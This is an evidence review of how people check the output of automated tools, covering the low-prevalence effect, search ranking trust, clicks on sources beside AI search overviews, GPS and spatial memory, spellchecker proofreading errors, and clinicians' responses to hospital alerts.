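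Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this prevalence effect in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. Reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of pictures or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study of planted test items as a remedy, cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. It also notes that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

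In most vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in screening, the image stays in view until the examiner moves on. Checking a draft or summary is like screening in this respect, because the text stays on the screen as long as the reader wants.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have all the time they need. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation, which is that people want more evidence before they report a target and may also stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects hardly changes.

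The first part can be worked out with the threshold *c* that Wiczorek and colleagues used to measure compliance. Suppose that half of all outputs are wrong, and a reviewer misses 10% of the errors and wrongly objects to 10% of the correct outputs. Her ability to tell the two apart is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

which is about 2.56, and her threshold is zero. Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts is

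*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d*′,

where *p* is the error rate. If the error rate falls from 50% to 10%, the best threshold rises from zero to 0.86. A reviewer who adopts it misses 34% of errors instead of 10%, although she is as perceptive as before. Her false alarms fall to under 2%, and 95% of her verdicts are right. Had she kept the old threshold, only 90% would be.

When errors are rare, missing many more of them can thus be the best response if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but in cancer screening and airport security a miss is worse. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at an error rate of 10% would be zero, and the reviewer should go on catching 90% of errors. People who raise their threshold anyway are judging whether something is probably an error, when they should judge whether an error is likely enough to be worth reporting.

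Inattention also contributes to missed targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people from the general population search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of pictures, and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, asking reviewers to report weaker suspicions would solve only part of the problem, because a reviewer whose mind is wandering has no suspicion to report.

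The prevalence effect also depends on whether people learn if they were right. In studies that Caruso and colleagues review, people who searched for road hazards or for a type of abnormal blood cell showed the effect when they received feedback after each decision, but not without it. With feedback, people repeatedly learn that "nothing there" was the correct answer, so they come to expect it. Without feedback, people who sort objects into categories sometimes do the opposite and count doubtful cases as members of the rare category. Miss rates from experiments with constant feedback may therefore overstate how much the rarity of errors affects people at work, who seldom get feedback.

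### When looking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), that missing a machine's failures does not prove complacency. A person with several tasks should look only rarely at a machine that rarely fails, and will therefore miss some failures even when monitoring as well as they can. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for ten seconds before it clears, and an operator with other duties does best to glance at it every 30 seconds. On average, this operator will catch only one fault in three. Watching the gauge continuously would catch them all, but the other duties would suffer.

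To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often a well-informed person would check the machine, given how often it fails, how much harm a missed failure does and what other work there is. The researcher would then have to show that people check less often than that. The 1993 experiment compared participants with one another, not with such a standard, so it shows that people with a steady routine missed more failures but not that they were watching too little. The same objection applies to the finding that monitoring gets worse as reliability rises, because under the cost-benefit account people should also check a more reliable tool less often.

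In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a multitask flight simulation, calculated the best strategy and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. They calculated that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation used higher-penalty strategies, but they became more efficient over time, whereas complacent people should have drifted further from the best strategy. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore conclude that complacency does not fit the pattern. This conclusion depends on the penalties they assumed, and with other penalties the best strategy might well vary with reliability.

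The Berlin experiments used a different standard, the set of readings needed to fully check each diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues' students opened 60% of the relevant readings, well short of that standard. Manzey and colleagues' students came close to it, but were judged by a shorter list of strictly necessary readings. The researchers had told students to check the aid's work, so those who skipped readings were at least not following instructions. But the list can't be used to judge whether a complete check is worth the trouble after a long run of correct diagnoses. Effort did matter to the students. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the faults that were easiest to verify, but 91.1% for those that also required them to intervene in the system.

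Moray and Inagaki's objection applies much less to the students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. An operator saving attention for more important work has a reason to skip a reading, but not to make the effort of opening it and then ignore it.

### Short sessions and low stakes

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by making mistakes. Manzey and colleagues paid each student €70 for completing the study, however well the student did, and the space capsule was imaginary. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weaken the prevalence effect, so people whose mistakes have real consequences may check more carefully than these students did. On the other hand, the students had just been trained, had been warned that the machine could fail, and knew that they were in an experiment. Few office workers check under such favorable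 conditions, so checking in ordinary work could be either better or worse than in the experiments.

The experiments' short duration is a more serious problem. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects which usually develop over months and years had to develop within a couple of hours in their laboratory, and that they cannot tell how this changed the size of the effects. Their longest sessions included about 20 diagnoses, fewer than the 30 drafts the office worker handles in a day. If checking declines with the number of uses, the experiments cover roughly her first day with the tool. They could not have detected a decline that depends on weeks passing.

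## Long comparisons of search engines, GPS and spellcheckers

People have used search engines, satellite navigation and spellcheckers every day for decades, long enough for even a slow decline in checking to appear. But researchers who study these tools have mostly measured trust, meaning how readily people accept what the tool offers, or skill, meaning how well they do the task without it. Neither is a substitute for measuring checking, because a driver who has forgotten how to find her way across town may still read every road sign, and a writer who trusts his spellchecker completely may still reread each page for style.

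### Trust in the order of search results

A search engine lists pages in order of likely usefulness and shows a snippet for each, usually the title and a line or two of text. A searcher can check the order by reading several snippets before choosing one. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of college students searching with Google (*In Google we trust*, 2007). Some students saw the results in Google's order, others saw the top two swapped, and others saw the whole list reversed. The students strongly favored links near the top, even when the snippets there were less relevant. Students who got worse results examined them more closely but were less successful at their tasks.

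*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same three arrangements. The two teams overlap and the experiment is probably the same one, so the papers should not count as independent evidence. A server between the students and Google rearranged the results of live searches, and no student suspected it. Separate judges rated which snippets were more relevant. The table covers searches shown in Google's order or the swapped order. It includes only those where one of the top two snippets was rated more relevant than the other and the student clicked just one of the two.

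| More relevant snippet | Student clicked only the first result | Student clicked only the second result |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 searches | 2 searches |
| The second | 15 searches | 9 searches |

Students chose the second result much more often when it was the better one, but even then they chose the worse result at the top in 15 of 24 searches. All these clicks came from around a dozen students, so the proportions are rough.

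Both papers measured trust, but the eye recordings also give some evidence about checking. An earlier group of 29 students saw Google's results in their usual order. Before clicking the first result, they had looked at the second 56.8% of the time and the third 30.2%. In about four in ten of these clicks, they had apparently not compared even the top two. The true share is probably a little lower, because the eye tracker missed some glances. It registered a look at the clicked result itself only 90.6% of the time.

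*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Position still influenced where the students looked, but relevance was now the strongest predictor of what they clicked. When the researchers reversed the list, about half of the first clicks went to Google's top result, even though it was at the bottom of the page.

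The comparison can't show that anyone's trust in Google fell over the decade, although the title suggests it did. The second experiment tested different people in another country, most of them students of library science or related subjects, who may have taken courses on web searching. The German students also rated the relevance of the snippets themselves, after making their choices, whereas the American experiment used outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues consider the students' own ratings more valid, but people may rate a link more highly because they have just clicked it, which would make clicks seem to follow relevance more closely than they did. Ten more years of using search engines is only one of several possible explanations for the different results.

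The two experiments agree better on how people react when a familiar tool suddenly gets worse. The German students averaged 37.6 seconds on a reversed results page and 16.5 on a normal one. In the American experiment, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. Nearly all these students must have used search engines for years, and nobody told them about the change. Their reaction suggests that they weren't choosing the top link purely from habit.

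Some of the extra time went to reading further down the page to find the best result, which people would have had to do whether or not they had become suspicious. The searchers could also tell that something was wrong because they saw snippets that had nothing to do with the question. A false sentence in a well-written summary has no such visible sign of error.

### Searching instead of remembering

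People who try to remember a fact before looking it up have something to compare with the tool's answer. Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) tested whether using the internet makes people less likely to try remembering first. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are* (2016), one group answered a set of questions from memory while another looked up the answers online. Everyone then received a second, easier set and could search if they wanted. Those who had searched for the first set were more likely to search for the second, even when they had to get off a sofa and use an old, slow iPod touch.

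They also spent less time trying to remember before they searched. According to the publisher's announcement on Cision, *How the Internet is increasingly taking over human memory*, 30% of the participants who had searched for the first set of questions did not try to answer a single easy question from memory.

This experiment measured whether people turned to the tool, not whether they checked what it told them. Searching more often can itself be a form of checking, as when someone looks up a date that a colleague mentioned. But people who don't first try to remember the answer lose the easiest way to notice that the tool's answer is wrong. The change appeared after a single set of questions, much faster than the median of 66 days that Lally and colleagues found for a new daily habit. The experiment does not show whether the change would have lasted until the following week.

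A better-known claim is that people tend to forget information they expect to have access to later, and often remember where to find it instead. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported this finding in a 2011 paper, which Pearson (2018) summarizes.

Later attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. One was the first experiment in the 2011 paper, and they did not find its effect. That experiment had tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of computers, not whether people forget what a computer has saved. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they think the saving process is reliable. Their result suggests that people depend more on a tool they have found dependable, as the cost-benefit account predicts.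 But the study measured memory, and people who remember less may still check just as often.

### Clicks on sources beside AI summaries

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, short AI-generated answers that appear above the ordinary results on many search pages and link to some of their sources. The most direct way to check an overview is to open one of those sources, and browsing records show how often people do so.

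Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 American adults who let the organization record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI overview. When there was an overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was none, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with an overview (26% of visits) than after seeing one without (16%).

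Overviews appear more often for long searches and for questions, so the kind of search could explain some of the difference. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, using the same data and a statistical model that accounts for the length and form of each search and for differences between users. The difference remained, though it was smaller for longer searches. The researchers do not claim that the overviews caused it, because overviews were not randomly assigned.

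When a page has no overview, people usually click a result to get an answer. If the overview already contains the answer, they no longer need that click, so the fall from 15% to 8% doesn't show that people check less. The 1% figure is closer to a check rate, although people can also check an overview against an ordinary result. Even if every click on either kind of link were a check that revealed any error, people would have caught only about 9% of wrong overviews by clicking, assuming they were no more likely to click when the overview was wrong.

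Clicks are an incomplete record, however. The researchers could not see the pages as the panelists saw them, so they ran each search again in April and assumed that the same overview had appeared in March. They matched clicks against at most three sources per overview, so a click on a fourth did not count. Someone who checked an overview by running a second search would not be counted as checking it either.

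To test cause and effect, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026 (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*). For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of participants in this group and in the control group noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

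On searches that would normally produce an overview, participants clicked on an outside website 0.61 times per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 times when they saw it. They clicked on no outside website in 54% of these searches when the overview was hidden and 72% when it was visible. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, which strengthens the case that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%, up from 38% in their first draft.

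The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. There, participants who saw the overview clicked 0.32 times per search, compared with 0.60 for those who did not. When the overview was further down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google decides where to place an overview, so the difference between placements may partly reflect the kinds of questions people asked.

The experiment did not distinguish visits made to find an answer from visits made to verify one. If people who clicked despite an overview mostly wanted to confirm a single fact, their visits would probably have been shorter. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the time spent on the websites or in how often people went straight back, which is weak evidence that the remaining clicks were mostly ordinary reading.

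Links inside the overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. If that share also holds for searches that displayed an overview, people opened a cited source about three times per 100 such searches. This rate is higher than in the Pew data, but the comparison does not show that the rate rose over time. The browser extension recorded clicks directly, the participants came from an online recruitment service, and Google was showing overviews on about 42% of their searches. There is some evidence that overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable with AI tools. However, people can be comfortable with these tools without having used them for long, and neither dataset shows how individuals' clicking changed after they first saw overviews.

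People who use a chatbot instead of a search page visit websites even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found in records from American desktop computers that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session may contain many questions, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. But many people open ChatGPT to write or edit something, in which case there may be no source to visit. The Google figure is about twice the 15% in the Pew data, so the result evidently depends on what researchers count as a click.

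Eye tracking can detect checking that involves no clicks. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, showed 36 people in Melbourne ten search pages, each with an AI overview above the ordinary results. On average, participants spent about 27 seconds per page looking at the overview and 15 seconds on the results below it, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. One participant reported using the ordinary results to cross-check the overview, and eight of the 33 who answered written questions mentioned a need to check AI summaries.

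How participants divided their time between the overview and the results depended on the task. When they only had to find a fact, they spent 32.9 seconds on the overview and 13.5 on the results. When they had to understand a subject, they spent 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had removed the source links from the overviews because the links did not work with their equipment, so participants could not use the most direct way of checking. Some said they distrusted the overviews partly because they lacked sources. Being in a laboratory may also have made participants read more than they would at home.

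People say they click through to sources far more often than the records show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, one third of respondents said they consistently click through from AI answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Even if that third clicked on only one in ten of the overviews they saw and everyone else never clicked, people would open a source on 3.3% of pages with an overview, assuming they all searched equally often. That is over three times the rate in the Pew data. However, the two groups of people differ, and the survey respondents may have been thinking of searches that mattered to them. Many said they verify answers about health and politics through traditional sources.

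### GPS and the sense of direction

Unlike the search studies, research on GPS includes a test of the same people years apart. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS in their lives, then had them find their way through virtual environments without it. Those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory.

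Both results concern skill, and nobody recorded whether the drivers checked their devices' directions. The first could mean that GPS weakens spatial memory, or that people with poor spatial memory use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS weakens it, because the heavier users had not turned to GPS out of a feeling that their sense of direction was poor, but people can misjudge their own sense of direction.

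The follow-up helps establish the order of events, but it is very small. With 13 people, a correlation has to be about 0.55 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with anything from a very weak relationship (0.07) to a very strong one (0.87). Only about a quarter of the original drivers took the second test, and they may not have been typical. The follow-up is a reason to run a larger study, but it can't show how fast the skill declines or whether it declines in most drivers.

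Skill still matters for checking because it affects what share of a tool's errors people catch. A driver who doesn't know that the airport is north of the city may look carefully at the map and still not notice that the device is sending her south. If long use of GPS weakens spatial memory, people could catch a smaller share of errors even if they look at the map as often as before. Researchers have looked for a similar loss of unaided skill among endoscopists who work with AI.

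*Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings* (Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz, 1997) tested how 48 drivers in a simulator responded to a navigation system whose traffic information was sometimes wrong. Drivers still found the information acceptable and useful when it was right 71% of the time. When it was right only 43% of the time, both their performance and their opinion of the system fell sharply.

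This experiment was short and measured trust more than checking, and its errors concerned traffic rather than turns. On real roads, drivers notice at once when a device directs them into a dead end, but not when it chooses a route five minutes longer than necessary, because they never see how long the other route would have taken. If the missing-feedback account is right, experienced drivers should stay alert to blocked roads but gradually come to overestimate how good their routes are.

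### Spellcheckers and the errors they miss

A spellchecker marks words that are not in its dictionary. It can catch "recieve", but a simple one misses "form" where the writer meant "from", because "form" is a real word. A writer who looks only at the marked words will miss errors like this.

Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005), in *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?*, tested this experimentally. Students proofread a business letter in Microsoft Word, some with the program's spelling and grammar marks switched on and others without them. Early results from 33 students, which newspapers reported in 2003, gave the average number of errors in the corrected letter according to the students' scores on a test of verbal ability:

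| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Higher verbal scores | 5 errors | 16 errors |
| Lower verbal scores | 12.3 errors | 17 errors |

The software made both groups worse, and the better writers lost most of their advantage. They had the skill to find the errors, since similar students without the software found most of them. With the marks on the page, they apparently treated unmarked passages as correct. This is reliance in Wiczorek and colleagues' sense, and a clear case of automation bias through omission.

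The spellchecker experiment is the most direct evidence on checking for any of the three tools, because the researchers knew where the errors were and could count how many the students missed. But the groups were small, with about eight students in each. The researchers also chose a letter on which the software would make mistakes, so the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary letters. Because the experiment compared people with and without the software's marks on one occasion, we can't tell from it whether the students had learned to rely on the marks over years of using Word or would have relied on them the first time they saw them.

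*"Mistakes Are a Fact of Life"* (Lunsford and Lunsford, 2008) covers a much longer period. It compares the errors in 877 papers by first-year college students from across the United States with those in earlier national samples. In the 1986 sample, before spellcheckers were common, misspellings were by far the most frequent error. Twenty years later they had dropped to fifth place, and the most frequent error was a wrong word. The overall error rate had hardly changed, going from 2.26 errors per 100 words in 1986 to 2.45.

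The kinds of error would have shifted even if students had proofread exactly as before, so the shift does not show that they stopped proofreading because they trusted the spellchecker. Suppose a draft contains ten misspellings and two wrong words, and the software removes nine of the misspellings. Wrong words then rise from a sixth of the errors to two thirds, although there are still two of them. Writers can also introduce wrong words by accepting the wrong suggestion from a spellchecker.

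The steady total is harder to explain this way. If software removed most misspellings and nothing else changed, the total should have fallen, so some other errors must have become more common. One possible reason is that students proofread less carefully. Another is that the assignments had changed. The papers in the later sample were more than twice as long on average, and more of them were arguments or research papers, which require citations and give students more chances to make errors. Lunsford and Lunsford counted errors in finished papers by different students, so they could not see how anyone had checked a draft.

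### How long anyone watched the same people

The studies differ more in what they measured than in what they found, and very few followed anybody for long.

| Study | What it measured | Longest period for the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues; Joachims and colleagues | Trust in rank; some checking, through gaze | One session |
| Schultheiß and colleagues | Trust in rank; some checking, through gaze | One session |
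| Storm and colleagues | Use of the internet instead of memory | One session |
| Pew Research Center; Chapekis and colleagues | Clicks on sources and results | One month |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks with and without overviews | Two weeks |
| Allawati and colleagues | Gaze on overviews and results | One session |
| Dahmani and Bohbot | Skill without the tool | Three years, for 13 drivers |
| Kantowitz and colleagues | Acceptance of wrong information | One session |
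| Galletta and colleagues | Errors missed in proofreading | One session |
| Lunsford and Lunsford | Errors in finished papers | None; different students each time |

None of the long comparisons of search engines, GPS and spellcheckers measured how often the same people checked a tool in their first month of use and again in their twelfth. The only one that followed the same people for several years measured their skill. The apparent fall in students' trust in Google over a decade comes from comparing two different groups, so it does not show that long use makes people more skeptical.

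There is better evidence that people overlook errors a tool does not flag, and that their reaction to a bad tool depends on whether they can see its mistakes. Searchers given a scrambled list of results looked longer because they could see the irrelevant snippets. Proofreaders often missed unmarked errors, even if they wrote well enough to have found them on their own. A wrong figure in the middle of an AI summary is more like an unmarked error than a scrambled list. People who have learned to spot bad search results may therefore be less prepared for bad summaries than their years of experience suggest.

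## Hospital records of how clinicians treat alerts

Hospital software logs each warning a doctor sees, what the doctor does about it and often how many seconds that takes. Data of this kind, which research on search engines, GPS and spellcheckers lacks, lets researchers follow the same doctors from the day a new alert appears.

### How an alert works

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks the drug against the patient's file, using a database of rules about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations. If a rule applies, a warning appears, usually in a window that the doctor has to close before going on. She can change or cancel the order, or override the warning and leave the order unchanged.

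Reminders concern care that is due, such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test, and usually appear when a clinician opens the patient's file. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied a system in which a clinician accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or by opening the suggested set of orders. Override rates for alerts are high almost everywhere, and the paper cites a range of 49% to 96%.

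### One alert from its first day

In March 2017, a hospital campus in Singapore introduced an alert about urinary catheters, which can cause infections if they stay in too long. It appeared whenever a physician opened the file of a patient whose catheter had been in for an extended period. The physician could order its removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click "dismiss". A dismissed alert came back the next time a physician opened the file.

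Wang and colleagues analyzed 66,049 of these alerts, which 1,152 physicians received by the end of 2018. The physicians dismissed 91.2% of them, mostly in under three seconds. Their average time on an alert fell from 5.90 seconds at the first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the 60th.

The alert quoted a guideline of about 20 words, which takes roughly five seconds to read. The average physician therefore had time to read it at first but not by the 60th exposure. But someone who has seen the same text 59 times can recognize it without reading it. A log of clicks also cannot show whether the physician considered if this patient still needed the catheter, which is what the physician had to check.

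The two averages also come from different groups. Physicians received 57 alerts each on average, so many never reached a 60th. Those who did probably saw more catheter patients than their colleagues and may have been quicker from the start.

The physicians may have been less careless than the dismissal rate suggests. Dismissed alerts kept coming back, so there were about 35 alerts per patient on average. If physicians dismiss an alert ten times and answer it the eleventh, they have dismissed 91% of the alerts, but someone has still reviewed the catheter. In Singapore, physicians answered 5,813 alerts for 1,874 patients, or about three per patient, though some patients may have had none.

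Wang and colleagues used the habit-strength equation to test whether dismissing the alert had become a habit. They started each physician's habit strength at zero, since nobody had seen this alert before, then raised it with each dismissal and lowered it with each answer. They compared each physician's responses at times of higher and lower habit strength. When habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on the assumed speed of learning. The association held for physicians at all levels, from interns to senior specialists.

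However, habit strength calculated this way is a weighted average of a physician's past dismissals, with recent ones counting most. Using physicians' unweighted past dismissal rates gave similar results. The results therefore show that physicians who have recently dismissed many alerts tend to dismiss the next one, which would also happen if they had a lasting good reason to dismiss them.

Calculated habit strength can predict dismissals that are not automatic. A physician with no habits might spend one month in charge of a ward's catheters and the next as a visiting specialist who leaves catheters to the ward team. In the second month she would dismiss every alert, so her calculated habit strength would rise and then predict her dismissals well. Wang and colleagues do not claim that habit caused the dismissals. They adjusted for the type of ward, the number of alerts and the length of the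 patient's stay, but not for who was responsible for the catheter or whether the patient needed it.

In the records Ancker and colleagues studied, when clinicians overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient, they overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it the first time. Here too, the clinicians may have acted from habit, but they may also have had the same good reason each time.

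### Slower declines

Responses can decline even when each person sees very few alerts. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks while their software alerted them to patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The physicians' response rate fell by 2.7% with each successive period. According to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, each period lasted two weeks, and the response rate started at about 50% and was still 35% in the last week.

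Ancker and colleagues later described the 2.7% as a weekly decline, but that would have left a response rate below 19% after 36 weeks. A decline of 2.7% every two weeks gives about 31%, much closer to what Embi and Leonard observed.

Referrals to the trial fell faster, from about 33% to 9%. The physicians may have tired of the alert, but they may also have had fewer suitable patients left to refer, since some of those they saw later would already have joined the trial or refused.

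Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports a total of 907 alerts, or about five per physician in eight months. That is too few to form a strong habit. With the learning rate of 0.05 that Wang and colleagues tried, five dismissals in a row would raise habit strength only to 0.23. The physicians may instead have tired of alerts in general. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a 2023 trial that also used alerts to recruit patients. On days when physicians saw one of the trial's alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones.

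Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) report in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large academic medical centers rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Opioid painkillers triggered more of these alerts than any other kind of drug. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) counted 342,338 opioid alerts at two Boston hospitals over the same decade and found that the override rate for these alerts had reached 89.7% by 2013.

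A rise of 4.3 percentage points in nine years is slow. Staff also came and went, so the figures do not show that any one doctor became less attentive. The alerts may have got worse as mistakes accumulated in patients' files. Légat and colleagues describe a group of patients whose files listed a penicillin allergy despite a negative skin test. Of the 55 who returned to the medical center within a year, 20 had the allergy put back on their record without a proper reason. If wrong entries like these become more common, even careful doctors will override more alerts.

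### Overload and desensitization

Ancker and colleagues point out that "alert fatigue" can refer to two processes, overload and desensitization. In overload, clinicians get so many uninformative alerts that they cannot pick out the important ones, so clinicians who get more alerts should accept a smaller share of them. In desensitization, clinicians respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before, so they should respond to a new alert most often at first and less often over time.

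Ancker and colleagues tested both predictions with three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so a heavy workload alone does not seem to explain the lower acceptance.

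The first figure implies that adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five, her acceptance rate would fall to 9.8%, and she would accept 0.49 per visit. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the lower acceptance. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have had patients for whom the advice was less suitable.

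Other evidence on overload is mixed. An influential review that Ancker and colleagues cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax and text found that each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

Ancker and colleagues could use only six new reminders and 46 clinicians to test for desensitization. Acceptance dropped after an early peak for only one reminder, for flu vaccines, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and acceptance of the remaining three followed no clear pattern.

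This is weak evidence against desensitization, partly because six reminders are so few. The clinicians were also already getting a median of 4,227 reminders a year and accepting about 19% of them. If they had become desensitized to reminders in general, they might never have paid much attention to a new one in the familiar format. Ancker and colleagues also had no record of how long clinicians spent reading. Clinicians could accept a constant share of reminders while spending steadily less time on each, so the result does not contradict the faster handling in Singapore.

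Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a less intrusive design at a hospital in Seoul. Warnings appeared as a line of text beneath the prescription, and doctors could carry on without closing them. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received about 2.7 million warnings and overrode 61.9% of them, which is fairly low compared with other hospitals.

Cha and colleagues counted a warning as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged, so their results are only loosely comparable with those from other hospitals. The warnings appeared while the doctor was still typing, and over half concerned doses. Some doctors may therefore have been counted as accepting a warning when they were only finishing the entry as they had always intended.

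Despite the less intrusive design, the override rate began to rise after about a year, and its average was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among doctors who received more warnings. The study included only doctors who prescribed in every month, so staff turnover cannot explain the increase. However, the number of warnings also rose after the first year. The hospital updated its database of rules every month, and a change in the rules could have produced more warnings that doctors had good reason to ignore. The whole hospital had started using the system at about the same time, so the effect of a year's experience is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in 2017.

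The number of alerts that each person received before the change differs enormously between these studies:

| Study | What changed | Alerts per person by then |
|---|---|---|
| Embi and Leonard | Responses fell from about 50% to 35% | About 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Handling time fell from 5.90 to 2.43 seconds | 60 |
| Cha and colleagues | Overrides began to rise | About 1,950 |

The last figure assumes a year at the median rate of 37.5 warnings a week. The studies measured different responses, so their numbers should differ somewhat, but not by a factor of nearly 400 if repetition alone made people stop responding. Responses probably also depended on how useful the alerts were and how many other alerts people received.

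### Bad alerts and good drafts

The cost-benefit account applies to reading alerts as well as to checking drafts, but the relevant measure for alerts is the positive predictive value (the share of warnings that point to a real problem) rather than the error rate. A better alert system should therefore lead people to read alerts more, even though a better drafting tool should lead them to check drafts less.

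Many hospital alerts are poor. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one American medical center in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug definitely matched the substance on the patient's allergy list in only 9.7% of the alerts. Some of the rest were still valid, because related drugs can cause the same reaction. Among the opioid alerts that Topaz and colleagues studied, 38.2% of the listed reactions were side effects, such as an upset stomach, rather than true allergies.

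There is less evidence that improving alerts makes clinicians pay attention to them again. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This could have happened without any change in the pharmacists' behavior. If they overrode 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

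Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be matching probabilities, meaning that they respond to warnings about as often as warnings turn out to matter. This is a poor strategy unless they can tell good warnings from bad ones. If one warning in ten is justified and a clinician responds to one in ten at random, she will miss about 90% of the real problems.

### How many overrides were right

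Most overrides appear to be justified. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians overrode 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, 5.5 million of them wrongly. On these figures, about 90% of the overrides were right. The wrong ones led to an estimated 196,600 cases of harm, or about one for every 290 overrides overall. Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happened to patients after clinicians overrode drug-allergy alerts, and it reported that harm was infrequent. Doctors often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that the benefit outweighed the risk.

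A high share of correct overrides does not show that doctors read the alerts. If nine alerts in ten deserve an override, a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be right nine times in ten. To tell whether she reads them, one would have to compare how often she overrides justified and unjustified alerts. If the rates are equal, she is probably not reading the alerts, or at least not learning anything from them.

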